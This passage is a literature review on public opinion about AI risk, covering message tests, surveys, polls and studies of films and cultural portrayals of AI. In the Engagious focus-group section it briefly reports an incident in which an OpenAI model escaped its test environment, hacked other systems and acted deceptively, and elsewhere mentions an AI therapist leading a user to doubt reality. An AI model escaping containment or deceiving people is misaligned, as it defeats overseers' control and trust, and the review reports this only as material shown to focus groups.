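Campaigners have come closer to making people choose, because they want to know which message to spend money on. Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, are alarmed about extinction. They want voters to demand laws that would make it less likely, but think that talking about extinction has failed to produce that demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports their test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

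Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages. A single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy line about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued on psychological grounds that extinction messages don't work, partly because people avoid reminders of death, so they weren't neutral about the outcome.

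The result is some evidence against the view that catastrophe stories are so gripping that they push everything else aside, because stories about jobs did better in a direct comparison. It doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, since nobody in the test read a catastrophe warning before judging present harms. A message can also take front-page space from other stories even if it doesn't move readers.

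People who listen to a catastrophe warning for longer seem to take it more seriously. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket.

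Most of those 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one, but the group is too small for this to mean much. The survey is weak evidence about how the public would respond to the same arguments, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, one of the two authors was the speaker, and there was no comparison group.

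Kestin and Soares's study provides no evidence on whether catastrophe warnings distract people from present harms, because they didn't ask about present harms. They asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. But respondents could agree with that wording, which comes from the 2023 extinction statement, without giving up any other priority.

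The tone of a warning affects what people want done about it. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One focused on the dangers, one on efforts to prevent them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article on the dangers raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers calling the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, without a clear difference between them. Roniger wrote the articles and acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion, and that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

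*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories with an identifiable victim increased it more than statistics did. This may partly explain why a lawsuit over one teenager's death drew so much attention to companion chatbots. It also suggests that everyday harms can raise concern more easily than extinction, because extinction has no identifiable victims yet.

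By the summer of 2026, campaigners had a real incident to use. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk, with men and women tested separately. The research firm wanted a message that would win support for safety rules from both conservatives and liberals. The report doesn't identify a client or give the number of participants, so its findings are best treated as tentative.

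In July the script went from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to future catastrophe, and cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

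The August groups also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Piper feared that such films make people laugh at the risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry that they make people group an AI takeover with superhero villains. Participants in these groups thought of the films and still took the danger seriously. But Engagious had changed two things at once, one of which was that the August script admitted the risk sounded like Hollywood. Either change could have prompted the film references, and the groups don't show whether the films helped people take the danger seriously.

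### Warnings in the other direction

If one AI danger can distract people from another, stories about lost jobs and biased software might make people less concerned about catastrophe. Critics rarely consider this effect, perhaps because most of them would welcome it. It matters a lot for someone like Trippenbach, who proposes talking about jobs and children to reduce the risk of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help show how reading about immediate risks affects people's ratings of catastrophe, since one group in each study read only about those risks. A chart in their article shows each group's catastrophe ratings in Study 3, with margins of error. But they give coefficients only for the catastrophe headlines, and don't discuss how the headlines about immediate risks affected those ratings. They have published the data, so another researcher could calculate the effect without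 recruiting new participants.

The Engagious groups heard about current problems first and still became alarmed about catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the idea that hearing about current problems reduces concern about catastrophe, because no group heard about catastrophe alone, and such a group might have been more alarmed. The firm had expected the current problems to make what followed more credible. In July they evidently didn't make it credible enough, since conservatives remained unconvinced until they heard about a real incident.

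Battiston and colleagues asked a question that could reveal whether one concern displaces another. After reading the politician's statement, participants wrote down only two arguments for or against government intervention, so someone preoccupied with jobs might leave out everything else. The pessimistic statement raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points. The researchers originally sorted the arguments into eight kinds, including that AI is bad for humanity, but merged these into four for their main analysis, so the published result can't show what the extra mentions of jobs replaced.

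Campaigners may not need people to worry about catastrophe. Engagious found that participants supported its proposed rules, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, replacing concern about catastrophe with concern about present harms would do little to weaken support for those rules. It might still weaken support for rules that make sense only to people who expect a catastrophe, such as a halt to training more powerful models.

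### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would have to expose people to competing concerns for longer than a minute. Researchers could send several thousand people short news items three times a week for a month. They would randomly assign whether each person's items included warnings of AI catastrophe and, separately, whether they included reports of present harms. Everyone would receive the same number of items, with news unrelated to AI making up the difference. Comparing people who got only the catastrophe warnings with people who got neither would test the distraction hypothesis. Comparing people who got only the reports of present harms with people who got neither would test whether those reports reduce concern about catastrophe. The people who got both would resemble ordinary newspaper readers, and their responses would show whether catastrophe warnings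 weaken the effect of reports about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

Printing the Terminator's picture beside the warnings for half of the people who received them would test the image as well.

At the end of the month, researchers should first ask participants to name whatever dangers of AI come to mind, because a list of risks would remind them of harms they might have stopped thinking about. Each person could then divide 100 points among public concerns, including several unrelated to AI. If extinction and biased software were the only choices, any points added to one would have to come from the other, so the experiment would show distraction whenever concern about extinction rose. Suppose the group that read no AI news gives 10 points to AI catastrophe, 30 to everyday AI harms and 60 to everything else. If the group that read about catastrophe gives 20, 30 and 50, the extra points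 came from other concerns, such as crime or the climate. If it gives 20, 20 and 60, they came from everyday AI harms.

Participants give up nothing when they allocate points, so their allocations may not match what they would actually do. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. Researchers should therefore also give participants real money to divide among charities or keep, and let them choose freely which articles to read. The choice of articles would measure attention directly.

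The researchers would need to repeat the questions a couple of months later, and to say in advance how large a fall in concern would count as distraction. Detecting small effects would take many participants, since halving the margin of error in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 3 would require about four times as many people. But if, after a month of catastrophe warnings, people named as many everyday harms as before and gave as much money and reading time to those harms, critics would have to look for evidence of distraction in newsrooms and ministries instead.

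## Do reassuring portrayals lower concern?

If critics of the companion and progress imaginaries are right, pleasant pictures of AI make people worry less about it. Someone who reads an article saying that AI will save energy may worry less about its electricity use. This is ordinary persuasion, and it is harmless if the article is accurate. The critics usually have a worse effect in mind, that the reader will also stop thinking about a danger the article never mentioned, such as the power of the company that sells the software. Most experiments so far have tested only for ordinary persuasion.

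### Good news about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short positive text about AI and the environment, a short negative one, or nothing. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text said that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries.

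Participants then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100. People who had read neither text thought AI would be slightly good for the environment, with an average of 8.5. The positive text raised that average by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, so both were persuasive on the subject they discussed.

The effect on support for regulation was much smaller. Among people who read no text, average support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was 41.7. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points. The p-value was 0.069 on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.14 on a two-sided test. This result is too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation. Among people whose positive text cited a news article, support fell by 6.0 points, which was significant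 on the one-sided test. But the source of the text made almost no difference elsewhere in the study, so the combined figure is the better guide. Even if the 4.2-point fall is real, people who read the positive text still clearly favoured stricter regulation on average.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked how AI would affect humanity, which comes closer to testing whether good news makes people overlook other dangers. The positive text had no clear effect on the answers (+1.8 points, p = 0.57). It did make people about 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, even though it was about buildings and never mentioned chatbots, so good news about one kind of AI can evidently increase demand for another. The negative text lowered expectations for humanity by 10.5 points, but it discussed AI in general, so this result doesn't show that bad news affects views beyond its own topic more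 than good news does. The study included no question about the power of AI companies.

In another experiment, in May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. One article promised better health care, more efficient work, personalised teaching and safer streets through face recognition, presenting a surveillance tool as a benefit, as critics of the progress imaginary would expect. This article raised people's ratings of AI's future effects by 0.40 on a seven-point scale but did not reduce their support for federal regulation. An article about the risks lowered the ratings by 0.80 and raised support for regulation by 0.21.

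Very short messages seem to do even less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used a single sentence saying that AI can make people safer and improve their lives. Of those who saw it, 59% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no such message. A sentence about the end of humanity lowered support to 55%.

German readers trusted AI more after an article about its benefits than after one about its risks, but the difference depended on how the article described the AI. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed the benefits and another stressed the uncertainty and possible harm. When the article described the chatbot plainly, trust was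 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who read the benefits version. When the article also called the chatbot warm and empathic, or precise and objective, the difference nearly disappeared, because those descriptions raised trust among people who read the risk version. The experiment had no neutral article, so the benefits version could have reassured readers or the risk version could have alarmed them.

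### Human-like words and friendly chatbots

The warm description in the German experiment, a small example of the companion imaginary, slightly weakened the effect of a warning. It raised trust by 0.28 points, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after Silva Luna and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points. Presenting a chatbot as a precise, objective machine may therefore reassure readers of a news article more than presenting it as a friend.

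An American study found that describing AI in human-like language had almost no effect on people's views of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 718 people to read seven or eight pages about either the language models behind chatbots or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on shopping and video sites. Half the participants read a version with human-like terms, which said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read the same material without those terms. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

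Hou and colleagues compared the groups with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control and safety testing, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result on the remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, and afterwards they rated AI's effect on society much less favourably, so a single reading session can change at least some opinions. They also became less confident in safety testing, but this is weaker evidence because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. The second set may simply have drawn more sceptical answers. Even the catastrophe articles had no clear effect on views about loss of control.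 The study therefore doesn't show that one session can change those views, which makes its finding that human-like wording didn't change them less informative.

Saying that a model "thinks" is also very different from presenting it as a friend. Hou and colleagues chose neutral explanatory articles and did not ask about emotional dependence. They note that human-like language might still matter if people encounter it every day for years.

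In their second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues tested something closer to a companion. They had 868 Germans chat with a program to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and kept to the facts. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not trust it more or find it more useful.

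This counts against the argument that human-like cues invite trust and that trust then lowers scrutiny. But connection without trust could still lead to dependence, since a person can miss someone whose advice they doubt. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew over four weeks of conversations, a change that a single short chat could not reveal. The German participants also answered rather carelessly, which makes real effects harder to detect. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude people who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but relaxed the rule when they found it would remove about three-quarters of the sample.

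Cheng and colleagues studied how images of AI relate to trust outside the laboratory by collecting metaphors for AI from Americans. Over the course of the study, human-like metaphors became 34% more common, while the average score for competence fell by 8%. Time, age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12% of the differences in how much people trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%. The same addition raised the share of differences explained in willingness to use AI in future from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and the 57 who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

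These figures show that people's metaphors for AI are related to their attitudes toward it, but the attitudes may well come first. Someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a wise friend than a thief. Women described AI in human terms more often than men but trusted it less, which further complicates the relationship. Cheng and colleagues asked about trust and future use, not about dangers, so their study can't show whether people who picture AI as a friend overlook any dangers.

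### What people think of unprompted

To find out what people overlook, researchers have to let them answer in their own words. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) did this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, which asked 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, such as someone using Waso to find a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. Half the participants read only about how the chatbot was being used, then described something that could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts, and judged how likely it was.

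When people had to think of a failure themselves, about 28% described poor or unsatisfactory answers and about 27% described invented information. They rarely mentioned malicious use, how companies collect and use data, or companies' failure to explain what their systems can and cannot do. Li and colleagues think people notice problems in a chatbot's answers but miss what happened before the chatbot reached them. One participant wrote that AI was "non biased and fact based".

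That explanation doesn't depend on people imagining AI as a companion. Users can see a wrong answer but not the data the model learned from, whether they picture a friend, a tool or a monster. Using AI may matter, since people who didn't use generative AI raised data collection more often than people who did. Li and colleagues suggest that some people may avoid it because they object to how companies gather data.

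One participant said that AI had cured psychological problems caused by their parents, and that they sometimes used chatbots as companions. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that people may use AI in risky ways without recognising the risk. The participant could equally be describing real help accurately, and this is one answer among hundreds.

People were much better at recognising some dangers than at thinking of them on their own. When a scenario described the failure for them, they generally rated misuse by people as more likely than technical faults. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays thought it very likely. People who don't name a danger may therefore still take it seriously once someone mentions it.

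Most of the study's scenarios had participants imagine themselves as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged them from thinking of users as a source of harm. The researchers also left out AI's demand for energy and other resources, because it doesn't usually show up in a single conversation. Neither does concentrated power or a slow loss of control. Because 93% of the participants used generative AI, the results may not describe Americans who avoid it.

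### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Opinion polls from 2026 show no sign that reassuring portrayals of AI have lowered concern among the American public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. Familiarity with a helpful assistant was evidently not enough to reassure the public as a whole.

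*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 Americans, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

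President Trump had given his United Nations speech on "super intelligence" two days before the interviews began. A majority of Republicans still called the pace of AI too fast that week, which would not have happened if the progress imaginary determined what people noticed. It may have had a weaker influence. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. That gap of 5 points was 22 in the AP-NORC poll, so Republicans may have moved towards the president's position over the summer. But different pollsters ran the two surveys, and the parties' answers can differ for reasons unrelated to any image of AI.

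Respondents to the AP-NORC poll rated jobs and loss of control about equally, so neither image can have kept the public from noticing loss of control. But "keeping AI under human control" is easy to support, and some respondents may have thought of rogue machines while others thought of a doctor checking a computer's diagnosis.

Concern about misinformation is harder to compare with these figures because AP-NORC didn't ask about it as a priority. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except misinformation and unhelpful answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk, but Li's participants seldom raised data collection on their own. Worry about privacy may therefore be widespread, but not what people think of first when they use a chatbot.

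The polls offer only indirect evidence about concern over dependence and concentrated power. Pew found that one American adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support, but this measures behaviour, not worry. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a YouGov poll in May in which Americans expected AI to benefit high earners and technology giants and to hurt low-paid workers. People can expect a company to get richer without worrying about it gaining power.

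### Dangers missing from the list

AP-NORC asked Americans about six priorities: human control, workers, the environment, the economy, innovation and competition with other countries. None covered dependence, such as lonely teenagers relying on AI, or the concentration of power in a few companies, so the results do not show how much Americans care about these risks.

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah interviewed for the Associated Press story in Fortune, raised company power anyway, complaining that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Two interviews can't measure public opinion, but they show that people may have concerns a questionnaire doesn't record.

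Leaving out an option distorts a poll more when people have to choose a single greatest worry. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 worry most about jobs, 25 about misinformation, 15 about loss of control, 15 about company power and 15 about dependence. If a pollster offers only jobs, misinformation and loss of control, the last 30 people have to pick something else. If half of them choose jobs and half choose loss of control, the results will be 45% for jobs, 30% for loss of control and 25% for misinformation. The results will omit two of the worries and rank loss of control above misinformation, even though more people worry most about misinformation.

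Adding options to a poll can also change which concern ranks first. In a Politico poll, 29% of respondents were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about lost jobs, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Without the two electricity options, more than half the respondents would have had to choose another answer, and jobs might well have come first. The poll also asked about building data centres locally, which may have made people think of electricity.

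Even the option of having no opinion affects poll results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 63% of respondents said "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% weren't sure. In AP-NORC's poll, almost nobody was undecided, and 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow. Nearly the same share in both polls thought AI was moving too fast, which suggests that this worry is firmer than satisfaction with the pace.

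When people rate each item separately, as they did for AP-NORC's priorities, leaving out a danger doesn't distort the other results. But the poll then has no figure for that danger, and a legislator may mistake the gap for a lack of public concern. Popular images of AI may influence which options pollsters include, but pollsters may also copy last year's questions or follow the arguments in Congress.

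A longer list can suggest worries that people didn't have, so it is not necessarily more accurate. To distinguish suggested worries from existing ones, pollsters could first ask everyone an open question about AI's dangers, then randomly give half the respondents a list that includes dependence and company power and the other half a list without them. If many people chose the added dangers but few had named them, those worries would be easy to prompt but rarely on people's minds. If hardly anyone named or chose them, critics would have a much stronger case that the public overlooks them.

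## Do films and national stories shape what people fear?

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to a reporter, was more worried about self-driving trucks. If the film makes people afraid of anything, it would most likely be autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten the public.

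Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarise on Good Authority, a political science website. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, asking some about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". Half the sample first said which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots, and then gave their views on the weapons. The other half got the list afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder of the films significantly affected opposition to the weapons. When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

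The test could have missed a small effect. Carpenter had earlier described a wording test on the blog Duck of Minerva, probably using the same survey, with 500 people per label. The difference between groups of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points. People who read the drier wording may have thought of the Terminator anyway. A reader of the post worried that "killer robots" would make the issue easy to belittle, much as Piper worried about the Terminator, but the label didn't noticeably reduce opposition either.

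A small group of science-fiction enthusiasts, who had seen many of these films, was the exception. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just gone through the list. But Young and Carpenter couldn't randomly assign how many films people had seen, and people who seek out stories about technology going wrong may already have distrusted armies and machines. The stronger reaction to the list is better evidence, because the researchers randomized who saw it first. It suggests that enthusiasts connect the films with real weapons, although a result confined to one small subgroup can easily be a fluke.

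Other surveys link science fiction with enthusiasm for technology. Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched science fiction nearly every day were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers than people who rarely watched it. The gap was about 0.8 points on a five-point scale after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and other factors. Yet the series *Black Mirror* shows people imprisoning and torturing uploaded minds. If frightening stories simply made viewers afraid, heavy viewers should be consistently more worried than others. The mixed results make it more likely that the surveys partly reflect who chooses to watch science fiction.

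Other factors do change Americans' views of autonomous weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. The weapons' purpose seems to affect people's views more than their name does.

The image may still have influenced the campaign. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. She was studying "constitutive" effects, meaning that fiction may supply the ideas people use to discuss a weapon, whether or not it makes them more hostile to it. Campaigners had told her earlier that they chose the "killer robots" label mainly to attract journalists, and she thought it had worked. They were unlikely to call their own slogan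 scaremongering, but they were open about using films. In February 2014 the campaign's website ran an article titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who was continually struck by how much the *Terminator* films influenced debate about these weapons. A film can affect journalists, specialists or a president who watches it without changing the average answer in a survey.

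### Futures that people can picture but don't expect

Fiction could also influence what people imagine without changing their opinion of a weapon. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked for this influence in *Envisioning AI futures*, using interviews with 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied technical subjects. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students imagined a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was, and in a separate part of the interview said what they expected.

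The 60 students found bad futures easier to describe than good ones. Many thought of *The Terminator* first, and about a third used films as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" Fifty students brought up science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. Another student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it. When describing good futures, students hoped for better health care, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, and the societies they imagined were often much like their own with less housework.

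Few of the students expected the disasters they could picture so well. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it had some truth but was greatly exaggerated, and placed the most dramatic outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the films' gloom so much that they became more positive about AI.

This is some evidence against the availability argument, which holds that an event seems more likely when a compelling story about it comes easily to mind. The students had such a story in mind but discounted it because they knew it was fiction. The films seem to have influenced which outcomes they feared, such as an uprising or a machine dictatorship, without making those outcomes seem likely. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film, which is similar to Piper's complaint.

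Vicsek and Pinter also argue that the students focused on dramatic, distant risks and paid less attention to biased algorithms, job losses and misinformation, especially in the earlier interviews. This focus may be partly due to the study's design, because Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine the world 50 to 100 years ahead, and a student thinking about the 2090s has little reason to mention a biased hiring program.

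The difference between the two sets of interviews is more informative. By 2024 many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions. *The Terminator* was no less famous than before, so it can't have done much to stop students from thinking about those everyday harms. But the later interviews involved different students, and interviews with 60 people from one city can't show how common any of this is.

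The interviews also can't show that films caused the imbalance between bad and good futures. One student said that a future in which everyone is happy has less drama. Disasters may be easier to describe than good societies, even for people who have never seen a Hollywood film.

### What a whole story can change

Experiments with longer stories can separate a story's influence from its audience's tastes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three such experiments, with 272 adults and more than 700 college-age people. In the first, some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, novels in which young people rebel against a cruel elite, and then watched scenes from the film version. Support for violent political action was about eight percentage points higher in this group than among participants who read and watched nothing.

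The second experiment included violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no dystopian politics. Those scenes made no significant difference. In the third, some participants read and watched real news of Thai government forces using tear gas and water cannon against protesters. The news hardly affected their views, while the fictional rebellion again raised support for violence by seven or eight points. Jones and Paris report on the website Good Authority that they found no evidence that dark fiction makes people more mistrustful or apathetic about politics.

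So fiction can change opinions, sometimes more than news does. But the opinion that changed here was a moral judgement about when people may rebel, and people can change their minds about that without thinking that the society in *The Hunger Games* is coming. A film about hostile machines might similarly make drastic action against AI seem more acceptable to people who still regard an uprising as fantasy. This is a guess, because Jones and Paris didn't test films about AI.

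In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, a full-length film about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the friendly robot that assists him, or a film about the inventor of a time machine. Students who watched *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what care robots are, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large about two weeks later. They were not significantly more willing to use one (+0.16 points, p = 0.54).

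With so few participants, the study could easily have missed an increase of half a point in willingness. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which a clearer idea of the robots led students to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and this made them more willing to use one. The study randomly assigned the film each student saw, but not how they felt about robots afterwards, so the later steps are only correlations. The gain in clarity is also less impressive than it sounds, because one question asked whether students could name chores that robots might do for elderly people, and *Robot & Frank* had just shown them some. Still, like the Hungarian students' dystopias, the film gave people a definite picture without clearly changing what they wanted.

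In an earlier experiment by two members of the same team, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Appel and colleagues also cite David Rapp's finding that people use information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but less so when the story has a fantastic setting. If that applies to AI, a plausible film about a care robot or a voice assistant may persuade viewers more than one about a killer robot from the future. But the *Robot & Frank* study didn't ask participants to rate any dangers, so it can't show whether a likeable robot makes people overlook them.

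### Robots as friends in Japan

Comparing countries might reveal the effect of growing up with one kind of story, which a single film can't reproduce. Japan is the usual example of a country whose stories feature friendly robots, such as Astro Boy, the heroic robot child of comics and cartoons. Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* reports the writer Thomas Ramge's view that the Japanese see robots as friends, the Chinese as colleagues, Americans as servants and Europeans as enemies, but doubts that research supports such strict divisions. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* (Yam and colleagues, 2023) suggests three reasons for differences between Asia and the West: history, religion and exposure to the technology. The religious argument is that Shinto and Buddhism separate people less sharply from the rest of nature, and that in Shinto even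 objects can have spirits.

If popular images of AI filter which risks people notice, people in Japan should worry about different dangers, not simply worry less. Suppose that in a country with many stories about hostile machines, 40% of people fear loss of control and 40% fear lost work. If both figures were 20% in a country with friendlier stories, a general liking for technology could explain the difference. If instead 20% feared loss of control and 40% feared lost work, the stories would be a much better explanation, because only the fear they concern would be lower.

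A large recent survey doesn't allow this comparison because its question doesn't show what concerned people. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), researchers asked people in 25 countries whether AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 21% of Israelis, 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans, according to New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Japan was also among the least concerned countries, but The National (2025) lists it after South Korea, India, Israel, Nigeria and Turkey. The share who were equally concerned and excited was 55% in Japan and 53% in Germany, where people supposedly see robots as enemies.

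Studies of chatbots as companions give some evidence of a cultural difference. Researchers asked 675 students at a Canadian university how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. The students preferred the friend, but the gap between friend and chatbot was smaller among students of East Asian descent than among those of European descent. A second study, of 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States, found similar differences, and participants' tendency to see technology as humanlike helped explain them.

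The Canadian study also compared students of East Asian descent by birthplace. Those born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation less than those born elsewhere, which suggests that upbringing matters a little. But students of East Asian and European descent did not differ significantly in their belief that natural things have spirits or minds, so the study does not support the religious explanation. Participants in both studies answered questions about imaginary conversations and how they felt about them, but were not asked to rank AI's dangers.

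Other findings don't fit the image of Japan. In 2006 Bartneck and colleagues found that Americans were more positive about robots than Japanese people were. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), 1,100 people in ten countries rated how human an AI seemed. The Japanese and South Koreans were in the same group as the Americans and Germans, and that group's average rating was 3.29. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found the AI more human, with an average of 3.98.

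*Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024) compared what Americans and Japanese people wanted from a voice assistant. The Americans leaned more towards longer, more sociable conversations and an assistant that acted as a caretaker. The evidence so far fits stories about China better. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) found that Chinese users approached conversational agents more socially and emotionally than Americans, who concentrated on tasks.

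One result does concern a particular danger. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children or provide personal care. This is surprising because Japanese people supposedly see robots as friends, and that image is supposed to obscure worries about dependence much like this one. Perhaps stories about robot companions have led people in Japan to think more about which tasks they want to keep for humans, as *Her* seems to have done for some of its viewers. But the study can't show that stories made the difference without answers to the same question from a country whose fictional robots are less friendly.

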